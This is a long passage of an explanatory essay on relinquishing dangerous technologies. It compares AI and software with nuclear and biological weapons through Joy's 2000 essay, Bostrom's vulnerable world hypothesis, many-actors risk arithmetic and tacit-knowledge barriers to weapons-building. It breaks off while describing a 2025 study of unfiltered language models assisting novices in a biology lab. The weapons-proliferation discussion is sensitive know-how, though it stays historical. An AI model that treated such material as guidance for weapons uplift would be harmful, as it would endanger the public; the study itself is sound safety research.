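# Relinquishing Dangerous Technologies: Information Technology Compared with Weapons of Mass Destruction

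## What it means to relinquish a technology

To relinquish a technology is to decide not to develop it, or not to keep it, when one could do either. The word is used in arguments about new technology mostly because of Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy suggested that people should "proceed with great caution" if human extinction is even a possible outcome of technical progress. He then went much further, concluding that some technologies are too dangerous to develop and that people should stop seeking the knowledge that leads to them.

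Others had said similar things, usually from outside the industry. In a news report published as the issue went on sale, Markoff (2000) was struck most by who had written the article. Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, and co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology.

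### Joy's case in outline

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that technical progress would speed up until people became robots or fused with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such ideas as science fiction, but now he was hearing them from someone whose record he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He turned the page and found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend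 of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy based his timetable on developments in computing, his own field. Moore's law is the observation that the power of computer chips grows exponentially, and until 1999 Joy had expected it to fail around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which builds circuits out of single molecules, persuaded him that it could hold for another thirty years. If it did, manufacturers would by 2030 be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to make an intelligent robot possible.

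Joy grouped the technologies he feared as genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR. Genetic engineering could produce a plague, by accident or as an act of war or terror. Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom, could yield tiny devices that copy themselves and crowd out natural life, an outcome that people in the field nicknamed "gray goo". Robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, could lead to a species that makes improved copies of itself and displaces its makers. All three technologies could create things that replicate themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once.

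Joy contrasted GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Governments had developed those weapons largely in their own laboratories for military purposes, and the work had required rare materials, secret information or large plants. GNR had obvious commercial uses, and companies were doing nearly all of the development. Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough for misuse, a prospect he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

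Joy considered two other remedies before settling on relinquishment. He rejected emigration into space because it would abandon most people on Earth and the dangers might well follow the emigrants. He rejected defensive shields against each technology because they would come too late and be about as dangerous as the technology they guarded against. That left relinquishment as "the only realistic alternative", which he defined as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This argument by elimination depends on considering every plausible option, but Joy did not rule out ordinary regulation, which lets a technology go ahead within rules. He cited the American decision of 1969 to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He thought enforcement would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, and scientists willing to take an oath and expose colleagues who broke it. He was gloomier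 in an interview with Markoff, where he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, lists writers in every decade from the 1910s onward who imagined machines that multiply out of control. Eric Drexler gave the idea its modern form in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that had first impressed Joy with the promise of nanotechnology. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler warned of artificial plants that would out-compete real ones and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Unlike Joy, he concluded that nobody could slow the pace of change and that people should therefore get better at foresight, according to Foresight International's review of the book, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*. He founded the Foresight Institute for that purpose.

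The example of the atomic scientists influenced Joy most. After leading the building of the first atomic bomb, Robert Oppenheimer worked on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed handing nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. A version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946 and failed. Within ten years, both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that a race is very hard to end once it has begun, so the decision to give up a technology has to come before it starts.

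### Weapons of mass destruction, information technology and dual use

"Weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The phrase predates the atomic bomb. History News Network's *WMD* traces it to the London *Times* in 1937, in connection with the German air force. It entered diplomacy with the UN General Assembly's resolution *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), which created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

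In 1948 another UN body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, specified the other weapons, which neither earlier use had done. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes the commission's definition, which covers "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. The commission included radioactive material weapons, which scatter radioactive substances with an ordinary explosive, although none existed in 1948. In 1990 the UN still knew of nobody producing them.

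Time's *Armaments* reports that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, wanted the commission to use a looser definition that included any invention that could kill people and wreck property on the scale of an earthquake or an epidemic. Software that could do that much harm would qualify under Lindsay's wording, whatever its makers had intended. The 1948 wording also allows for new inventions, but only if they are weapons, and most software is not. Comparing information technology with WMD therefore draws an analogy between two dangers and does not place software in a legal category.

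Information technology stores, copies and processes data and instructions. It includes software, networks and artificial intelligence (AI), and Joy did not fear all of it equally. He had worked on computer networks for twenty-five years and considered runaway replication there "a nuisance" that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. He was alarmed by replication that does damage in the physical world. Computing contributed to that danger by supplying the power to redesign genes and materials, and it would also supply the robots' intelligence. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, an October 1999 talk that was a short first version of the essay, Joy had already said that people might well create artificial intelligences exceeding their own within a century.

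The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* recommended the essay but did not take this part seriously. It pointed to the "relative failure of artificial intelligence" and raised the possibility that someone might one day prove that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. That already looked doubtful in March 2000. Chess is a narrow test, but three years earlier IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which its programmers could hardly have done themselves. The review was right to treat the machine's intelligence as the point in dispute, since the robot's body adds little to the fear. A program in a data centre could have the intelligence without the body, and an operator can copy it like any other file. For this reason, the "information technology" in the comparison with WMD has come to mean mainly AI.

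A technology is dual-use if the same knowledge or equipment serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. Read loosely, this definition covers almost everything. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* lists nanotechnology alongside trucks, computers, boots and warm clothes, all of which an army can use. It is more useful to ask how easily the two kinds of use can be separated. Joy believed that in 1945 the commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and that inspectors could measure bomb tests and radioactivity. The GNR technologies, he wrote, "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". Anyone who gives up the harmful uses of such a technology must either find a way to separate them from the peaceful uses or give up some of the peaceful uses as well.

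### The scale from regulation to relinquishment

The alternative to relinquishment is control, which allows a technology to exist but limits who may have it and how they may use it. At least five positions lie between light control and complete abandonment, each more restrictive than the last.

Regulation leaves a technology open to anyone who follows the rules, as when the US Department of Agriculture reviewed genetically engineered crops and, by Joy's account, approved about fifty of them for unlimited release. Non-proliferation limits who may have a technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members to do without them. A moratorium halts work until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Biologists began one in 1974, when they put off certain experiments that spliced genes between organisms until a conference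 could discuss the risks. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only the most dangerous capability or design within a field. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) gives the example of a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would never build devices able to replicate in a natural environment but would carry on with everything else. Full relinquishment gives up the whole technology, as the members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed to do with biological weapons.

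Regulation and non-proliferation control a technology without relinquishing it. A moratorium resembles relinquishment while it lasts, but the people who observe it expect to resume their work, so they keep their laboratories, staff and notes.

Where a decision falls on this scale depends on how one defines "the technology". The 1972 convention is full relinquishment if the technology is biological weapons, but fine-grained relinquishment if it is microbiology, nearly all of which went on as before. Much of the quarrel over Joy's essay comes from this ambiguity. Kurzweil defined relinquishment as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research" and took Joy to want whole fields closed, including nanotechnology. He rejected that as damaging and futile but accepted the fine-grained kind, and said they disagreed about the "granularity" of what to give up. Yet Joy wrote of relinquishing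 "certain GNR technologies". He also thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, which suggests he did not want to end genetic engineering. Joy seems not to have decided how much he wanted to give up.

He stretched the word in another way when he called the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal a form of relinquishment. Under the proposal, states would have given up nuclear weapons work, but only by passing it to an international agency. On the scale above, this is control, and about the strictest non-proliferation possible, since only one body would hold the technology.

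### Use, possession and research

The scale measures how much of a technology someone gives up, but relinquishments also differ in which activities they stop. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states renounced the use of gas and bacteriological methods in war but remained free to manufacture and stockpile both, as the History News Network points out. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Giving up research would be a further step. A laboratory in a country that has joined the convention may still study anthrax in order to treat it, and much of what its staff learn would also interest someone who wanted to spread the disease.

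Joy's phrase about "certain kinds of knowledge" is aimed at research. He quoted Aristotle on the natural desire to know and granted that open access to information is a bedrock value, but held that a clear danger of extinction was reason enough to reexamine it. The precedents he offered, the biological convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, concern weapons. They show that states can agree to stop making something, but they are weak evidence on the harder question of whether anyone can agree to stop researching it. For AI, the corresponding steps would be to stop running a model, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and forgo the experiments that would teach people how to build it.

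A party can give up a technology alone or by agreement with others. The United States renounced biological weapons alone in 1969, without preconditions, and the treaty banning them came three years later. A state that acts alone does not have to negotiate or inspect anyone, but its rivals remain free to continue. An agreement binds the rivals too, but the parties then have to check that everyone complies. Individuals can also act alone. Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the atomic bomb project, called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction, and Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to give up his own work on software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. If only governments can build a weapon, a few of them can give it up on everyone's behalf. But if knowledge alone is enough, as Joy believed, an agreement between governments does not cover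 most of the people who could do the damage.

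## Why technologies open to individuals may be more dangerous than state weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and every one of them has cities that an enemy could destroy in return. Joy feared technologies that would give comparable power to people who have no cities to lose. He never set his reasoning out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge alone is enough to misuse these technologies.
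2. Anyone can copy knowledge, and nobody can call it back once it is out.
3. A great many people will therefore come to have it.
4. Some of them will want to cause mass harm.
5. What they release will replicate itself, so one person can do damage out of all proportion to his or her means.
6. Threats of punishment or retaliation do not hold such people back.

Joy's example of such a person came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge with a contagious disease. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. His argument depends on the premise about deterrence, though he left it unstated. If threats worked on everyone as well as they have so far worked on nuclear states, it would matter much less how many people had the knowledge.

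The harm that one act can do is separate from the number of people able to commit it, though the two are easy to confuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, estimates how many people one person could harm in different periods: five with a rock, a hundred with a bomb, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. But nobody could have carried out a nuclear attack alone in 1945, because building the bomb took the Manhattan Project and using it took a government. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the harm one act could do, while the number of people who could commit such an act stayed very small. Joy expected the GNR technologies to increase both the harm per act and the number of people able to cause it.

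### The many-actors calculation

Suppose n actors can attempt mass harm, and each does so in a given year with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If only a fraction s of attempts succeed, replacing p with p × s gives the chance of at least one success. All the figures below are invented.

| Actors (n) | Yearly chance that each one tries (p) | Success rate (s) | At least one success in a year | In 50 years |
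|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 states | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Each person in the second row is a thousand times less likely to try than each state, yet the million people together are far more dangerous than the states. That difference disappears in the third row, where only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. States have tested their weapons, so a success rate near 100% is a fair assumption for them, but not for amateurs. The argument therefore depends heavily on s, which is hard to estimate because few attempts are on record.

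The chance of at least one attempt in a year also depends on whether individuals' attempts are independent. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt drops from 63% to 43%, because nobody ever tries if p is zero.

A first large attack may also make later ones much harder. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017), a critique of predictions of bioterrorism, argues that such an attack would bring far more regulation and surveillance than the "War on Terror" did. The article counts an attack as catastrophic only if it kills a tenth of humanity. An attack that killed a million people would be the deadliest act of terrorism ever and would put every government on alert, but its death toll would still be several hundred times too small to meet that definition. Joy's argument therefore requires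 the catastrophe to come before any lesser attack has given warning, which the article considers possible but not very likely. This is a good objection to forecasts of repeated attacks, but it doesn't lower the chance of the first success, so much depends on how bad a first success could be.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used the same formula to estimate how long a technical civilisation can expect to last. E is the number of entities able to end civilisation, and P is the yearly probability that each will do so. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

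To estimate how many people work with genetic techniques, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for articles on them from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He thought a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. With E at that level and P at one in ten million, civilisation would have a median of about 700 years left and a 1% chance of ending within ten. He also imagined hospitals employing a million people who routinely write viruses to treat cancer patients. To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, each of those people would need to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, which he doubted human nature allows.

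In this model the technology never fails once somebody triggers it. Sotos accounts for this by restricting E to people who can both make and deliver a weapon. But writing five articles on genetic techniques is poor evidence of either ability, and he concedes that far fewer people actually engineer artificial organisms. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, his 700 years would become 70,000. He also had no data for P. The model does show how quickly small individual risks add up, even when almost everyone is harmless.

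### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the many-actors argument its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been discovered.

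Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. This did not happen because the materials for a bomb were scarce, which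 nobody had planned.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

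He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

- Type-1, "easy nukes": a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation.
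- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people go ahead because they have misjudged it. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

Joy's knowledge-enabled mass destruction is a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis also includes a danger from state weapons, Type-2a, and does not rank individuals above states as a danger. Bostrom illustrates Type-2a with the Cold War, when the superpowers held 70,000 warheads between them. Missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither side could hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack. If the submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first.

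The remedies differ, however. A Type-2a world becomes much safer if a few governments become more peaceful. In a Type-1 world, Bostrom suggests, halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The formula gives a much larger effect for the invented million, where halving p cuts the yearly chance of an attempt from 63% to 39%. Bostrom's figure is smaller because he assumes that nobody can say, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take to bring civilisation down. If one attacker is enough, halving a large number of them still leaves far too many.

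Deterrence fails for a similar reason. It may well work on extortionists, who want to survive and spend the money, but it has to work on everybody, and Bostrom thinks some people would act even if they were certain to be caught. He looks instead to surveillance intensive enough to stop them before they act.

### Self-replication as an amplifier

Bostrom compares two teams of five semi-skilled people, each working for a year. One produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. He thinks civilisation might survive in a world where such teams could succeed, since most cities would probably escape. The other team produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release, and in that world he thinks civilisation would last a few years. Both teams put in the same effort, but the biological agent copies itself. After 33 doublings, a single replicator becomes more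 copies than there are people on Earth. Growth stops when the copies run out of whatever they need, and an organism, a nanomachine and a program each need different things.

A virus uses the machinery of living cells to copy itself, and people carry it to new hosts without meaning to. It can die out if it kills them too fast. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the astronomer Martin Rees says that a more lethal virus tends to spread less, because dead hosts do not pass it on. In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States showed that researchers could make the H5N1 influenza virus both more lethal and more transmissible. Organisms also mutate. Sotos counts about 880 million ways to change two letters in the genome of an influenza A virus, and although few of the resulting viruses would work, a vaccine has to protect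 against those that do.

The self-replicating nanomachine is still hypothetical. Joy expected the breakthrough that would make it possible within about twenty years, and those years have passed without it. Without a host's cells to depend on, such a device would have to gather its own energy and raw materials and carry its own means of assembly. In the worst case that Joy quotes from Drexler, tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything would reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy pointed out that a simple laboratory accident could start this.

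A program copies itself faster and more exactly than any organism, but it needs computers that will run it, and their owners can disconnect or repair them. It can kill only through something a computer controls or someone who acts on its output. By 2019, replication over networks was already more serious than the nuisance Joy had described. Bostrom cited hackers that year who had shut down vital city services for ransom. Sotos adds that designed software probably varies less than evolved organisms, so a single attack might work on a larger share of its targets.

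Self-replication also changes who would want to use a weapon. Rees argues that governments, and terrorists with definite aims, hold back from contagious agents because nobody can predict where they will spread. He worries instead about a "deranged loner" who thinks there are too many people and does not care which of them die. Joy thought nanotechnology might remove even this restraint, since its makers could design a device to attack only one region or one genetic group. If replication works as these writers fear, it also weakens the reply that governments would respond to a first attack, because that attack could itself be catastrophic.

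### Who would try, and who would stop them

Rees had been making the many-actors argument for years. In a 2006 lecture, quoted in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), he warned that a global village will have its village idiots and that "just one could be too many". He meant people with the mentality of an arsonist or a writer of computer viruses. In a later interview, CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, he said that nobody can set off an atom bomb in a kitchen, but a person can mount a cyber-attack, tamper with AI or create a new virus.

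Rees also bet that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. He argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Covid-19 was easily deadly enough, but it would count only if it had escaped from a laboratory. The two men put off settling, and Ridley (2024) reported that they were due to settle at the end of that year. Members of a World Health Organization advisory group concluded in 2025, in an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. That favours Pinker but doesn't prove much about the risk, because even at 1% a year, there is a 96% chance of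 four years without such an event.

Pinker is surely right that few people seek mass death, but the risk depends heavily on how few. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series critical of such forecasts, argues that people who worry about the far future seldom consider how small a probability can be, and mentions values of 10^-10 and 10^-20. With a million capable people and a value of 10^-10 for p × s, the yearly chance of a success is only 0.01%. But the series offers these values for events such as a terrorist attack that causes human extinction, which would be far harder to achieve than a million deaths.

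People can also cause harm without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice when many research groups have the same dangerous information, since the least cautious group may decide the outcome. Bostrom calls a version of this the "unilateralist's curse". If enough well-meaning people can each publish a dangerous design, one of them will probably misjudge the risk and publish it. An estimate of p that counts only murderous people is therefore too low.

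Another objection is that people capable of such an attack tend to get noticed. Pinker argued that lone evil geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats, and plots that involve more people tend to fail through mishap, incompetence, defection or surveillance. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* mocks the imagined garage biohacker, who would have to design a pathogen, grow it, turn it into a weapon and spread it without falling ill or making the neighbours suspicious.

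The article's main case is less reassuring about detection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in 1993, but the attacks harmed so few people that they came to light only when police investigated the cult after its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground. Aum was a large organisation, yet the authorities missed its biological attacks. The cult's incompetence protected the public, and that protection weakens as biological weapons become easier to make and use.

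Wider access also equips defenders. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that large groups can generally use new technology sooner than small ones because they can pay for it while it is still expensive. Most people do not want to harm others, so groups that do will tend to be small, and defenders will usually have more technologies to choose from. Consistent with this, no non-state actor has ever built a nuclear weapon.

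This advantage shrinks as a technology gets cheaper, and even an effective defence may not reach people in time. Sotos points out that defenders against a new pathogen have to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, and then make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against, and that it is hard to retaliate against suicide terrorists. A state that falls behind in defence can still threaten to retaliate against another state, but that threat does not work against an anonymous attacker who expects to die, so its defences have to work the first time.

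## What it takes to turn knowledge into a weapon or a powerful AI

The many-actors argument starts from Joy's claim, which he did little to defend, that knowledge alone is enough to build a dangerous technology. If he was wrong, someone who has read all the relevant papers may still be unable to build one.

He did not say what he counted as knowledge. People can record some knowledge in words, diagrams or computer files and pass it to a stranger intact. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, like riding a bicycle. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, partly for political reasons. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared state control of science and argued that no state could possess what researchers knew only through their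 own practice. The idea matters for weapons because anyone can copy a document, but skill spreads slowly from person to person.

The four technologies below differ less in how much a builder can read about them than in what else the builder needs.

| What a builder needs | Nuclear weapon | Biological weapon | Malicious software | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Principles public since 1945, detailed designs secret | Mostly in published research | Public, with many examples | Partly published, partly company secrets |
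| Tacit knowledge | A great deal, much of it in engineering | A great deal, in handling living things | Some, learned at a keyboard | A great deal, among a small number of researchers |
| Materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Organisms from nature or laboratories | None | Advanced chips from very few suppliers |
| Facilities | Reactors or enrichment plants | A laboratory much like a medical one | A computer | Very large data centres |
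| People and time | Hundreds to many thousands, for years | Small teams to thousands, for years in the known programmes | One person or a small team, often for weeks | Large teams, for months |
| A second copy | Takes more scarce material | Grows, if someone keeps it alive | Takes seconds | Takes as long as copying a large file |

### Nuclear weapons

In 1964 the United States government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to test whether they could design one from unclassified sources. They worked part-time for three years, starting in the university library, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). A weapons designer then told them that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Declassified records from the National Security Archive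 show that the organisers concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. Nautilus makes the stronger claim that the only real obstacle was access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

The Nth Country Experiment, as Livermore called it, does not quite support that. Whenever the three wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and professional bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. A real newcomer would have had to run those tests or guess. The three also built nothing. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out that producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without being killed are separate problems from designing a bomb.

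Obtaining fissile material is the hardest of those problems. The workforce building the American wartime plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. This difficulty makes fissile material a chokepoint, an input so scarce that whoever controls it controls the technology. Physics also sets a minimum amount that a weapon needs, which no design can eliminate.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that skill is also a barrier, so people could, in a limited sense, uninvent the bomb. If designers stop work and train no successors, their unwritten knowledge is lost when they die. After perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again, even if it had the old drawings.

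Part of their evidence comes from the first atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their case, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

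MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer simulations only approximate an explosion, and that they relied on judgement formed by working beside experienced colleagues and watching tests. Dennis reports that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the United States had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

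The rest of the evidence comes from states that tried to copy an existing bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi tell their histories in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

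Britain sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and after the war they helped compile a working manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected all their atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it employed more than 5,000, including over 1,000 on the weapon itself, and the British had changed the design they set out to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China but still took several years to make it work. Iraq bought much of its specialised equipment abroad but had no bomb in 1991, after some fifteen years of effort. Its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981.

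All of these programmes except Livermore's had to produce fissile material while designing a weapon, so nobody can say how much of their delay came from missing skill, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Livermore's early history is better evidence on this question, because the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to American fissile material and to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore's designers were also trying out new materials and techniques, so inexperience was only part of the reason.

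The interviews have a weakness too, because many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to.

The objection to the word "uninvented" is stronger. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that building the bomb a second time would be "vastly easier", since everyone now knows that it can work. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a writer named Ford on how hard it can be to relearn weapons design after a long absence. Both can be right, because a task can be much easier than the Manhattan Project and still be very hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi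 accept that knowing the bomb can work makes it easier to build, and they concede two more points. People could learn some of the relevant skills in the nuclear power industry or in work with conventional explosives, and a group content with one crude device might need much less skill than the known programmes, which all aimed at a reliable arsenal.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people who had obtained the material could build such a device. He later signed a more cautious assessment, which held that they would need specialists in several fields and would still run into serious trouble. Nobody is known to have tried, so the question is open.

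Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes more modestly of "unmaking" the whole complex of materials, institutions and skills, with the loss of tacit knowledge as one part. The record best fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a state, but causes more early failures, higher costs and longer delays. Delay is useful because others may notice the programme in the meantime. South Africa's bomb programme was small and secret, yet American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

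### Biological weapons

The raw material for a biological weapon occurs in nature, and much of the equipment needed to make one is also used to make vaccines. Biological weapons have no single scarce input comparable to plutonium for nuclear weapons.

Even so, state programmes achieved much less than one would expect from their budgets. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), blames how governments organised them. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so specialists have to learn from one another's failures, but the secrecy of a weapons programme keeps them apart. Iraq's scientists had money and political support, but their products were crude. Even the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest programme, took years to reproduce one of its own anthrax weapons at a second site.

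In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel examined how researchers in New York State built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. She found that the work depended on hands-on skill that their published paper did not convey. When the researchers announced their result in 2002, many people had concluded that anyone with the sequence could do the same.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose anthrax attacks the authorities missed, is the best test of what a private group can do. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with advanced scientific training. A former graduate student from Kyoto University led the biological work. The cult tried botulinum toxin as well as anthrax, and neither is known to have killed anyone. Genetic analysis later showed that its anthrax was a strain vets use as a vaccine. Its nerve gas, however, killed about twenty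 people in two attacks. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons are easier for such groups to make than biological ones. This is only one case, and the cult's leader was erratic, but the cult had more money and staff than almost any lone attacker would.

These failures date from the 1980s and 1990s, and skills that were rare then may since have become common. Dennis cites PCR, a technique for copying DNA, which at first required a technician with "golden hands". Now a laboratory can buy a machine to do it. Language models might make such work easier still by guiding a beginner through each step.

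Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The only instruction either group received was safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours on how to use language models. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

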